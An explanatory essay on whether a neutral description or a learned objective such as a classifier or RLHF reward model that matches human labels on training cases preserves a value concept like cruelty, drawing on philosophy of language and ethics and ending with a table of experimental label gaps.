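# Whether an objective matching human judgments on training cases preserves the intended concept

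## Extension, meaning and learned objectives

A value-laden concept, such as cruelty, generosity or wellbeing, is one whose use normally expresses or implies approval or disapproval. People who want a machine to act on such a concept usually either write a neutral description that a program can check, or collect human judgments on a set of cases and train a program to reproduce them. For example, a website's operators who want to remove cruel remarks might write a rule against insults, or they might pay people to label thousands of remarks as cruel or not cruel and train a filter on the labels.

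The written rule raises a question that philosophers of language and ethics have discussed for decades, which is whether a neutral description keeps the meaning of the value-laden concept if it applies to exactly the same things. The trained filter raises the newer question of whether a program that reproduces the human judgments in its training data has learned something that can replace the concept the judges had in mind.

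Both questions involve something neutral that matches the verdicts of something value-laden. But the amount of matching involved is very different, and explaining the difference requires some old terms from logic.

### Cruel remarks and insults

Philosophers divide value-laden concepts into thin and thick ones. *Good*, *bad*, *right* and *ought* are thin. Calling an action bad condemns it but gives hardly any idea of what it was like. A thick concept also has substantial descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of *selfish*, which doesn't fit every bad act because a selfish agent must also give herself some degree of priority over others. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, called such concepts both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". The Internet Encyclopedia of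 Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains the first phrase as meaning that there is typically a reason to do or avoid something where a thick concept applies, and the second as meaning that whether the concept applies correctly depends on how the world is.

Purely descriptive concepts, such as *square*, *gold* or *wombat*, have no evaluative component. The distinction between descriptive and thick concepts is not sharp, and *honest* could count as either. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can split a thick concept into a description and a separate evaluation.

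*Cruel* is a thick term because someone who calls a remark cruel both condemns it and describes it, roughly, as made in order to hurt or without caring that it hurts. A neutral substitute would be a description meant to pick out the same remarks without evaluating them. "Insults the person addressed" is a natural candidate. Read narrowly, it covers any remark that attributes to its reader something most speakers consider a fault, and a person can apply that test without disapproving of anything.

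| | Remark | Setting | Cruel? | Insults the person addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You have no talent and everyone here can see it." | To a stranger who has posted a first drawing | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | "You're pathetic, crying over an animal." | To a man whose dog has died | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | "You are too stupid for this course." | To a student who has asked for help | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | "Thanks, that fixed it." | To someone who has answered a computer question | No | No |
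| 5 | "I would use less salt next time." | To someone who has shared a recipe | No | No |
| 6 | "The last bus goes at nine." | To a tourist planning an evening | No | No |
| 7 | "How brave of you to come back! Do tell everyone how the exam went." | In public, to a classmate, from someone who knows that she failed and wants to humiliate her | Yes | No |
| 8 | "You idiot, you actually did it!" | To a close friend who has just won a race | No | Yes |

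The two columns of verdicts match on remarks 1 to 6 but differ on remarks 7 and 8. The note about the exam is politely worded, but it is cruel because of what the sender knows and wants. The shout to the winner contains a plain insult, but between these two people it is affectionate. In both cases the correct verdict depends on the setting, and a program that receives only the words has no access to that.

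Moderation software can misjudge remarks much like the one to the winner. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) mention automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They list this among the problems with stating a system's values as plain text, in a prompt or a policy document, without any account of how the values are structured.

### Extension and intension

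In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) defines the *extension* of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. The extension of "cruel remark" is thus the set of all cruel remarks. Two well-known examples show that a term's extension is not its meaning and does not determine it.

The older one comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege and concerns names. "The Morning Star" stands for a body that people see shortly before sunrise, "the Evening Star" for one they see shortly after sunset, and both are the planet Venus. Someone told that the Morning Star is the Evening Star learns some astronomy, but they would learn none from being told that the Morning Star is the Morning Star. If the two names had the same meaning, nobody would have needed to look at the sky to find out that they stand for one planet.

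Quine makes a parallel point about general terms, writing that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". Quine says "perhaps" because whether every animal with a heart also has a kidney depends on how animals evolved, and zoologists can't learn that from the definitions of the terms.

In 1947 the logician Rudolf Carnap proposed that two terms with the same extension can differ in *intension*, an idea that much later work has built on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* reconstructs it, a term's intension assigns it an extension in every possible state of affairs, including the actual one. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings as things stand. If there had been another species of featherless biped, only the second term would have applied to it, so their intensions differ.

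Let *C*(*w*) be the set of things to which a concept *C* applies in a possible situation *w*, and let @ be the actual situation. The extension of *C* is the set *C*(@). Its intension is the function that takes each *w* to *C*(*w*). Let *H* be the concept of having a heart and *K* the concept of having a kidney. If all actual animals with hearts have kidneys, and vice versa, then *H*(@) = *K*(@). But in a possible situation *w* where some animal has a heart but no kidney, because another organ cleans its blood, that animal belongs to *H*(*w*) and not to *K*(*w*). One such situation is enough to make the intensions of *H* and *K* different.

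### Four grades of agreement

Two concepts *C* and *D*, or a concept and a learned rule, can agree to four different degrees.

The weakest relation is training agreement, in which *C* and *D* give the same verdict on every case in some finite training set. For example, "cruel" and "insults the person addressed" have training agreement on remarks 1 to 6.

Actual co-extension requires *C*(@) = *D*(@), meaning that *C* and *D* apply to exactly the same actual things, including things nobody has examined and remarks people will write next year. "Cruel" and "insults the person addressed" are therefore not actually co-extensive if anyone ever posts a remark like 7 or 8. On Quine's assumption, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are actually co-extensive.

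Necessary co-extension requires *C*(*w*) = *D*(*w*) for every possible *w*, meaning that *C* and *D* have the same intension. Having a heart and having kidneys do not meet this condition, but being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle do, since no possible triangle in ordinary geometry has three equal sides without three equal angles.

Sameness of meaning seems to require still more. It is trivial that an equilateral triangle is equilateral, but a schoolchild may have to work out that it is equiangular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) collects many such pairs, some of them with practical effects. A job applicant with a 40% chance of succeeding necessarily has a 60% chance of failing, yet people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the first figure than the second. "Furze" and "gorse", two English words for the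 same prickly shrub, do have the same meaning.

Agreement at a higher grade implies agreement at the lower ones. Concepts with the same meaning share an intension, concepts that share an intension share their actual extension, and concepts that share their actual extension agree on any training set of actual cases. (If the trainers used invented scenarios, necessary co-extension would guarantee agreement on those, but actual co-extension would not.) The converses of these three steps are false, as the examples of the triangles, the kidneys and the remarks show, respectively.

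Quine distrusted the upper two of the four grades. He argued that we can't use "necessarily" in the required sense unless we already understand what it means for a sentence to be true by meaning alone, and that every attempt to explain that notion leads back to sameness of meaning or to something equally obscure. He therefore thought that for most purposes agreement in extension is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about". This view suits someone describing a world whose facts are already settled better than someone building a filter, because the remarks people will actually make depend partly on how they react to the filter. The builder therefore has reason to care about merely possible remarks, whatever the standing of "necessarily" in logic.

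Philosophers currently disagree about whether expressions that necessarily have the same extension must have the same meaning. In *Hyperintensionality*, a debate with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, Fine (2026) argues that a language can properly distinguish between necessarily equivalent sentences, even when it describes the world. "Johnny is having ice cream" is true in exactly the same situations as "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate". But a parent who tells Johnny that he may have ice cream has not told him that he may have ice cream or ice cream and chocolate, because that would let him choose to have the chocolate as well.

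Williamson replies that all that matters about a property is which things have it in which possible worlds, and that people who sense a further difference are often mistaking features of words for features of the world. For example, "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds like a good explanation, but it sounds like nonsense if the ending is changed to "because furze is furze". Since "furze" and "gorse" are synonyms, the contrast cannot come from a difference in what they mean. If Williamson is right, a neutral description with the same intension as *cruel* would stand for the same property, and any remaining difference would be in the words and their use. On Fine's view, there could also be a difference in content. The dispute does not affect the lower grades, because both philosophers would agree that a match on six remarks is compatible with a difference in extension.

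### From labels to a learned objective

The simplest way to train a program on human judgments is supervised learning, which Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes as training a model to recognise and respond to patterns using labelled data. In the example of the cruel remarks, people label each remark in a collection "cruel" or "not cruel". The program, a *classifier*, takes in a remark and outputs a probability that its label is "cruel". At first its answers are useless. The training procedure compares each answer with the human label, adjusts the numbers inside the program to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times.

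The collection's *training distribution* is the range of cases from which the trainers draw their data, and how often each kind occurs. If they take comments that strangers leave under news articles, they will get many crude insults, few elaborate humiliations and hardly any teasing between old friends.

Labelling is attractive for value-laden concepts because nobody needs to define them. Gabriel notes that with such methods, people don't have to state moral principles in advance. They can show examples of good conduct instead, on the idea that they know it when they see it. Somebody still has to decide whose examples to use. The target is still the *intended concept*, the one the labellers meant the system to act on, which may differ from what the labels literally convey. Gabriel draws a similar line between a machine that follows instructions and one that follows the instructor's intentions.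 The warning example is King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold was granted literally.

Yes-or-no labels suit a filter. They suit a chatbot less well, since its answers can be better or worse in countless ways and people are inconsistent when they have to put a number on quality. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the standard remedy. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices a *reward model*, usually a language model itself, learns to give each answer a score. Writing *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to request *x*, the most common method assumes that

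probability that annotators prefer *y* to *y′* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))).

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

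Developers then use the scores to train another system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers with higher scores. The score replaces a goal that a programmer would once have written by hand, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this change as the defining feature of the method. The score is a *learned objective*, which means a scoring rule or goal that a system has acquired from training data.

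In the third step, the language model can be trained against millions of scores without anyone reading the answers. *WildReward* (2026) accordingly describes reward models as "proxies for human feedback", and Lambert calls them "proxy reward models of the true objective". Developers now combine this method with others, including one that rewards a model for answers a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematical problems. According to Lambert, preference learning mainly concerns style and subtle wishes that are hard to quantify. A concept like cruelty belongs in this category, since no automatic check for it exists.

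A comparison records which reply an annotator chose, but not why. An annotator might rank "You are too stupid for this course" below another reply because it is cruel, because it is an insult, or because it does not answer the student's question. Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that preference data mix values with impulse, habit and social pressure, and that a ranking cannot represent the reasons behind it.

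Even with perfect data, there is a limit to what the scores can guarantee, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state exactly in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Their theorem assumes that the trainers minimise the error over the whole distribution of comparisons instead of a finite sample, and that some set of scores fits the annotators' preferences. (If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores fit, and training yields only the closest approximation.) Under these conditions, the best-fitting reward model gives the annotators' own preference probabilities for almost every comparison in the distribution.

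The theorem does not extend to comparisons outside the distribution. Suppose annotators compared crude remarks only with other crude remarks, and polite notes only with other polite notes. Adding any constant to all the scores in one group would not change the accuracy on any of these comparisons, so the data would not determine whether the note about the exam is worse than the shout to the winner.

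A developer who reports that a filter reproduces its labels has therefore shown only that it agrees with them on the training cases. Good results on new remarks from the same source are evidence about that source, where remarks like 7 and 8 may be too rare to affect the figures. The philosophical question about neutral substitutes is whether a description that matches the concept on every actual thing, or in every possible situation, also preserves its meaning. This assumes a much wider match than the developer has shown. Even a favourable answer would help the developer only if there were a separate reason to believe that the filter's match with *cruel* extends beyond its training cases.

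## What a neutral substitute for a value word leaves out

Suppose someone improved the rule against insults until it applied to every cruel remark and to no others. The website's operators could then replace the word "cruel" in their policy with this neutral description and still remove the same remarks. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that any such word had a neutral description like this, which would leave out only the condemnation. In 1981 John McDowell replied that there may be no such description, and that someone who couldn't see the point of condemning cruelty might be unable to tell which new remarks were cruel.

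### Describing, commending and quoting

Hare held that value words both describe and commend (or condemn). In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he sorted them by which of these functions is more fixed. "Good" always commends, but the features that make a strawberry good are not those that make a car good. "Industrious" has a more fixed description. English speakers mostly agree about which workers are industrious, and a speaker who thinks hard work is foolish can still pick them out. Hare was a *non-cognitivist*, meaning he thought value words mainly express attitudes and guide choices, and only secondarily state facts.

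Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains why Hare expected a neutral match for every such word. Suppose you call an act tactful because it has a certain set of neutral features, *T*. Hare's principle of *universalizability* then commits you to making the same judgment about any other act with those features. The analysis of the word is

*x* is tactful if and only if *x* is *T* and *x* is good because it is *T*.

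The analysis needs the word "because", since an act could be *T* and good for some unrelated reason. But universalizability requires anyone who judges one act good because it is *T* to judge every *T* act good for the same reason. The evaluative half of the analysis therefore excludes no *T* acts, and *T* alone applies to the same acts as "tactful".

A speaker can also use a value word to describe without evaluating. An atheist guide might warn a visitor that a certain joke would be blasphemous in this village, meaning that the villagers condemn jokes of that kind. The guide needn't see anything wrong with it. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use, because a writer could mark it by putting quotation marks round the word. It comes close to a neutral substitute, since the guide and the villagers apply "blasphemous" to the same jokes. But the guide's usage depends on theirs. If most villagers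 stopped condemning jokes about their patron saint, the guide would have to stop calling those jokes blasphemous, while a villager who disliked the change could insist that they were still blasphemous.

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no neutral description could define "good", because someone who knows that a thing fits the description can still sensibly ask whether it is good. It makes sense to ask whether a pleasant thing is good, for example, but not whether it is pleasant. Moore concluded that goodness is a different property from pleasantness or any other neutral property. The argument doesn't support that conclusion, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. The argument supports only a difference in meaning between "good" and any neutral description. According to Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, Moore himself allowed that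 all and only good things might share some neutral property without that property being goodness.

### Slurs and their neutral counterparts

Slurs are the clearest examples of words that apply to the same things as other words but express a different attitude. The neutral counterpart of "Kraut" is "German", and on a common view the two words apply to the same people in every possible situation. A speaker who replaces the slur with "German" leaves out only the contempt.

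Hare used slurs to answer an argument that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot claimed that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Since calling an act rude condemns it, a neutral description would then entail a condemnation. Hare objected that, by the same reasoning, anyone who admitted that a person was German would have to accept a slur for Germans and the contempt it expresses. Words like "lewd" raise the same difficulty, because a person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. A defender of Foot can answer that refusing to use a word doesn't change what it applies to. A dried plum is a prune even if someone who accepts that it is a dried plum refuses to call it a prune.

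What the substitute preserves therefore depends on whether the evaluation helps to make a sentence true or only accompanies the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives evidence for both views. "Making fun of an insecure person is cruel and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction, which suggests that badness is part of what "cruel" means. But people who see nothing praiseworthy in sexual restraint tend to avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" as well as "Isolde is chaste". The denial and the question don't state that she is chaste, yet both seem to convey approval of chastity, so the approval appears to come with the word itself. Speakers can also sometimes drop the evaluation, as when someone complains that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hopes that next year's will be.

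Suppose "Isolde is chaste" is true only if sexual restraint is good in some way. If restraint is not good in any way, nobody is chaste, but a neutral description of sexual restraint still applies to many people. So if evaluations are part of what makes such sentences true, a neutral substitute will differ in extension from the value word whenever the evaluation is mistaken. If evaluations only accompany the word, the substitute keeps the same extension.

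### McDowell's outsider

Hare's account assumes that the neutral part of a value word is enough to show which things the word applies to. McDowell attacked this assumption in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). His targets were Hare and J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who denied that the world contains values for people to perceive. McDowell thought both were committed to dividing a value judgment into the detection of a feature that exists whether or not anyone values anything, and an attitude towards that feature. He called this division "disentangling". His argument against it has four steps.

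1. If a value judgment always divides in this way, then for every value word there is a neutral feature, or combination of features, that all and only the things it applies to have.
2. In that case, someone who didn't understand the attitude could learn to recognise the feature, and could go on to apply the word to new cases as its regular users do.
3. It is not plausible that such an outsider could always do this.
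4. Therefore value judgments do not always divide in this way.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives an example of an outsider. Some Chinese people would see filial piety in a grown man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreign visitor might watch several such dances and notice what they had in common, but have no idea why anyone calls them pious. The visitor would find it even harder to recognise filial piety in a quite different act, such as a daughter turning down a job abroad. In the argument, an outsider is someone who can't enter into the outlook even in imagination. A visitor who came to understand what children in that society think they owe their parents would no longer be an outsider, even if the visitor didn't agree with them.

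Most philosophers accept that value *supervenes* on neutral facts, meaning that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some neutral respect. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't guarantee a neutral description for every value word. If one remark is cruel and another is not, there must be some neutral difference between them, such as what the speaker knew, but the cruel remarks taken together need not have anything neutral in common. However long a list of cruel acts someone wrote in neutral terms, there might be no way to say in those terms why only these acts belonged together.

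Philosophers call this possibility *shapelessness*. A value concept is shapeless if the things that fall under it have nothing in common that a neutral description could capture. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes, observes that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt, or leaving a friend off the guest list for a party, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. Simon Kirchin's example is a child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder still.

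The thesis covers possible cases as well as actual ones. If it is true, no matching neutral description is part of what "cruel" means, and nobody could discover one by investigation, the way chemists discovered the composition of water. This is a strong claim, and nobody has proved it. McDowell said only that supervenience leaves room for it. Kirchin concluded that it may be true for all we know, and Väyrynen replied that it may equally be false.

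### Whether learners need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from the fact that neutral information changes our moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. If we then learn that breaking it saved a life, we think it right. If we learn next that many more people died as a result, we think it wrong again.

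Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument concerns learning. People learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. According to Tsu, the three think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern, which learners have picked up even if they can't put it into words. The pattern may be a disjunction. Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose that one feature, *F*₁, is common to chess and draughts, another, *F*₂, to draughts and tennis, and a third, *F*₃, to tennis and football. No feature belongs to all four games, but each game has *F*₁, *F*₂ or *F*₃, and someone who had grasped this could recognise a fifth game.

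Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield objected that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and nobody has managed to write one down even for "game". Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people often learn the features of typical examples rather than features common to all of them. Her subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people reason with rules that have exceptions. People who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

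These findings cast doubt on the idea that competent speakers must have found something common to every case. They give McDowell less support, because typical features and rules with exceptions can also be neutral, in which case an outsider could learn them too. McDowell's own explanation is that learners share reactions. People who grow up together come to find the same things funny, outrageous or in need of forgiveness, and these reactions let them extend "cruel" to new cases even if the cases have nothing neutral in common.

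But this explanation still implies a sort of pattern, since all cruel acts would at least strike such people in a certain way. An outsider could apply this description only by asking those people or predicting their reactions, as the atheist guide does with "blasphemous". So McDowell can admit that a finite learner needs some regularity and still deny that it is available to someone who ignores the insiders' concerns. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a regularity in the acts themselves, and people's ability to learn the word doesn't show that there is one.

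They also rely on what they consider a platitude, that words apply to things because of how the things are. They argue that if right acts were "a mess" at the neutral level, with nothing connecting them, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. Tsu replies that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. (Tsu also raises Saul Kripke's sceptical problem about what it is to follow a rule at all.) The example helps McDowell less than it seems to, because anyone can learn that jade is either jadeite or nephrite and go on to classify new stones. An outsider could learn to apply "cruel" just as easily if its list were as short.

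In moral arguments, people who defend abortion often have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't oppose glasses. Such challenges make sense only if neutral similarities matter to moral verdicts. *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith* (2008) accepts that people who argue this way are committed to the relevance of such similarities, and explains the commitment as a presupposition. That may well be the right account. Either way, a demand to explain why two cases differ morally requires only that they differ in some neutral way, which supervenience already guarantees. It doesn't require a feature that unites all the cases.

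### Analyses that leave the neutral features unnamed

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accepted that an outsider could not easily tell how a value word applies to new cases, but denied that this makes the word impossible to analyse. In their analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a distribution of goods is *distributively just* if it is good and has certain features that make any distribution with them good. These features must be of a kind that distributions have as distributions, but the definition doesn't name them. Its neutral part conveys only that the word concerns distributions, so finding out which distributions are just requires working out what makes a distribution good.

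They analyse courage similarly. A courageous act is good, it involves accepting harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and any act with this feature is good because of it. Here the description of the feature contains a second evaluation, in the word "goods". Someone who couldn't tell which goals were worth pursuing therefore couldn't even say what general kind of act "courageous" describes.

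These analyses separate description from evaluation and still explain the outsider's failure, because the neutral part of a value word's meaning doesn't fully determine what the word applies to. They differ from McDowell's view on whether any neutral description applies to exactly the same things. Roberts points out that if some set of neutral features always makes distributions good, an outsider could in principle happen on that set and apply the word exactly as insiders do, though this is very unlikely.

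Elstein and Hurka's analysis of justice also explains how people can share the concept even if they disagree completely about which things are just. Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, uses the political philosophers Robert Nozick and John Rawls as examples. Nozick thought that a distribution is just if people are entitled to what they hold, and Rawls that it is just if it conforms to two principles of justice. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, they meant the same thing by "just" and disagreed about which features make distributions good. But Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, seems to disagree with both of them about justice while holding it in contempt. If he is talking about the same thing, then "good" can't be part of what "just" means.

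### Shapelessness without anything evaluative

The observation that motivates shapelessness is that no one can predict from neutral features alone which new cases are cruel. Väyrynen objects to McDowell's followers that this isn't special to value words, because it happens with any word whose extension nobody can specify without using that word or relying on an understanding of it. "Painful" seems to be such a word, though it isn't evaluative. Some biological terms for bodily structures may be others. Knocking out a gene sometimes makes no difference to how a structure develops, while removing a small group of cells makes a great difference, so the instances of one structure may have nothing in common at the level of genes and molecules.

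If this is right, the difficulty of finding a neutral match for "cruel" may show only that cruelty doesn't reduce to anything else. It wouldn't show that evaluation causes the difficulty, or even that "cruel" has an evaluative meaning. McDowell might welcome the comparison. He thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in training, and that no one can describe the practice from outside it. Väyrynen answers that anyone who draws conclusions about value from shapelessness must then draw similar conclusions about many other subjects, which most defenders of the thesis have shown no wish to do.

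Many of the difficult cases also arise for a simpler reason, which is that the standard for applying a word changes with the topic of conversation. A hundred-year-old redwood isn't old for a redwood, and no bumblebee lives anywhere near that long, so the things people correctly call old have no particular age in common. Väyrynen argues that many value words work in the same way. A gift that is generous from a pauper may not be generous from a millionaire. To call an act selfish is to imply that the agent preferred her own happiness to a greater benefit for others, but the word doesn't specify how much greater. Someone can therefore know what "selfish" means and be unsure whether it applies only because she lacks a threshold. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen imagines a person about to spend £100 on shoes who wonders whether the purchase is selfish, since the money could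 go to famine relief.

Once a context fixes the threshold, the selfish acts share the neutral property of exceeding it. The same may be true of words that depend on several qualities, if the context settles which ones count and how much. A neutral description could then match a value word in one setting and fail in another, without there being anything mysterious about values. For example, "insults the person addressed" may be a fair guide to cruelty among strangers on a news site but a poor one among old friends.

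This limits what anyone can infer from people's reactions to a word. Speakers sometimes avoid a word they believe is true of a thing because using it would mislead or suggest an attitude they don't have. Väyrynen concludes that even in a stable community, the way people use a word can diverge from its extension, the set of things it is true of. A value word and its neutral substitute might therefore draw different verdicts from the same people even if the two had the same extension. A later experiment asked some people factual questions and others normative questions about the same items, and found that the two groups' labels differed.

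### The use Roberts finds for shapelessness

Debbie Roberts agrees that the outsider argument proves less than many philosophers have supposed. It works against Hare's analysis, on which *T* alone has the extension of "tactful", but not against Elstein and Hurka's. It also fails against someone who keeps Hare's two parts but gives up universalizability, holding that *T* makes some acts good and others not, in a way that no finite set of principles could capture.

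Roberts uses shapelessness differently, to state what it would mean for a thick concept to be *irreducibly* thick, so that it cannot be divided into a description and a verdict of "good" or "bad". It can be tactful, for example, to leave a conversation quietly, or to stay in it and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. If tact is irreducible, whether an act is tactful depends on its neutral features in each case, but tactful acts need not share any neutral feature, only their tactfulness.

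Shapelessness alone doesn't make a concept irreducible, because an analysis could accept shapelessness and add that the varying features make each act good. So Roberts adds the condition that calling an act tactful evaluates it without thereby calling it good. On this view, tact might on some occasion be neither good nor bad, and deciding whether it is would take another judgment.

This requires a weaker form of supervenience. Two acts could share all their own neutral features and still differ in tact because their surroundings differ. Two entire worlds would have to match in tact only if they matched in every neutral respect. A neutral rule that examined the act and a fixed amount of its setting could therefore always miss something, as a filter that reads only the words misses the cruelty of the note about the exam.

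Väyrynen's argument and Roberts's could both be right. Roberts concedes that there is no decisive argument for shapelessness, but claims that anyone who believes in irreducibly thick concepts is committed to it. Väyrynen denies that shapelessness gives anyone a reason to believe in such concepts. The two philosophers differ over "painful" and similar words. Roberts notes that "animal" may have no shape at the level of physics but still has a neutral shape, because being an animal is itself a neutral feature. Väyrynen would say the same about "cruel" if it turned out not to be evaluative in meaning.

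### Whether a perfect match makes two properties one

Jackson's earlier, more general argument in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) doesn't depend on how anyone learns a word. *Non-Naturalism*, by Jussi Suikkanen, introduces it with a story in which God makes the first world by creating only objects and their natural properties. If God needs to do nothing more for some acts in that world to be cruel, then the neutral facts settle which acts are cruel. Jackson concludes that cruelty is a *descriptive property*, meaning one that some purely descriptive expression could pick out.

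As before, let *E*(*w*) be the extension of a value concept *E* in a possible situation *w*. For each *w* and each thing *a* in *E*(*w*), take a complete neutral description of *w* and of *a*'s place in it. Let *D* be all these descriptions joined with "or".

Everything in *E*(*w*) fits *D*, because *D* includes a description of each such thing. Conversely, suppose something *b* in a situation *v* fits *D*. Then *b* fits the description of some *a* in *E*(*w*), for some situation *w*, so *v* is exactly like *w* in all neutral respects, and *b* has the place in *v* that *a* has in *w*. By supervenience, *b* must have the same value as *a*, so *b* belongs to *E*(*v*). So *E*(*w*) = *D*(*w*) for every *w*, which means *E* and *D* are necessarily co-extensive.

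Jackson then adds the premise that necessarily co-extensive properties are identical. The dispute between Fine and Williamson bears on this premise. The most common objection is that even if being equilateral and being equiangular are one property of triangles, the *concepts* differ. Jackson can accept this, because his conclusion is about what is in the world. But anyone who wants to replace a value word needs to distinguish the concept from the property. Even if *D* and "cruel" pick out the same property, someone could know that an act fits *D*, fail to realise that it is cruel, and sensibly ask whether it is, so Moore's question would remain open.

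Others deny that there is only one property. Roberts argues that someone who believes in shapelessness must deny that tactfulness *is* the long disjunction of neutral features from all tactful acts. To defend this, they would need an account of properties that excludes such disjunctions. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, use tin openers as an analogy. Tin openers are all physical objects, but physics has no concept of purpose and so provides no basis for grouping them together. Likewise, facts that give people reasons to act might all be descriptive without forming a group that makes sense in descriptive terms. McNaughton and Rawling add that even a neutral pattern would leave something out. It may be a descriptive fact that a remark will hurt someone, but on their view the fact that this is a *reason* not to make it is not descriptive.

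Jackson's description is also useless for classifying anything. It has a clause for every possible cruel act, each clause describes an entire world, and nobody could assemble it without already knowing which acts were cruel. Supervenience guarantees that a neutral description perfectly matching "cruel" exists, but no legislator could write it down and no outsider could learn it. A usable substitute would have to be much shorter, and the dispute between McDowell and his critics about patterns matters only for a substitute of that kind. The table shows what each position implies would be preserved if someone replaced a value word with the best neutral description available.

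| Position | Extension | Guidance on new cases | Attitude | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Survives, for a speaker with settled standards | Survives until the standards change | Lost | Lost, since a bare description commits nobody to a choice |
| Moore | May survive, even in all possible situations | Survives if someone finds a matching description | Not settled by the open question | Whether the thing is good remains an open question |
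| McDowell | May be lost, as there may be no matching description | Lost for anyone outside the outlook | Lost | Hidden from anyone outside the outlook |
| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | Survives | Survives for anyone who has learned the pattern | Can change with the wording | Any reason that the property gives survives, whatever people call it |
| Elstein and Hurka | Survives in principle | Survives in practice only with a view about what is good | Lost unless "good" goes back in | Lost unless "good" goes back in |
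| Väyrynen | Often survives within one context | Often survives within one context | Lost, whether it came from the word's meaning or its use | Depends on matters separate from shapelessness |
| Roberts, on irreducibly thick concepts | Lost | Lost, as each case needs a fresh evaluation | Lost, though it need not have been for or against | Lost from view, as the description omits the feature that matters |
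| McNaughton and Rawling | May survive | Doubtful, as the grouping may make no neutral sense | Not settled by their argument | Lost, as being a reason is not a descriptive fact |

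## Experiments on factual and normative labels

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that two ways of enforcing a rule give different verdicts, even though they should agree when the rule mentions only the features it forbids. A moderator, for example, can note which forbidden features a remark has and then apply the rule, or can judge directly whether the remark breaks it.

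The researchers made up four rules, each with three factual features, and stipulated that anything with at least one of the features broke the rule, so "breaks the rule" and "has one of these features" applied to the same things in every possible situation. Each gap in the table is the difference between the percentage of people whose answers about the features implied a violation and the percentage who said the rule was broken.

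| Setting | Features that break the rule | Average gap, ignoring direction | Average gap, counting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
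| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points | Under 8 points |

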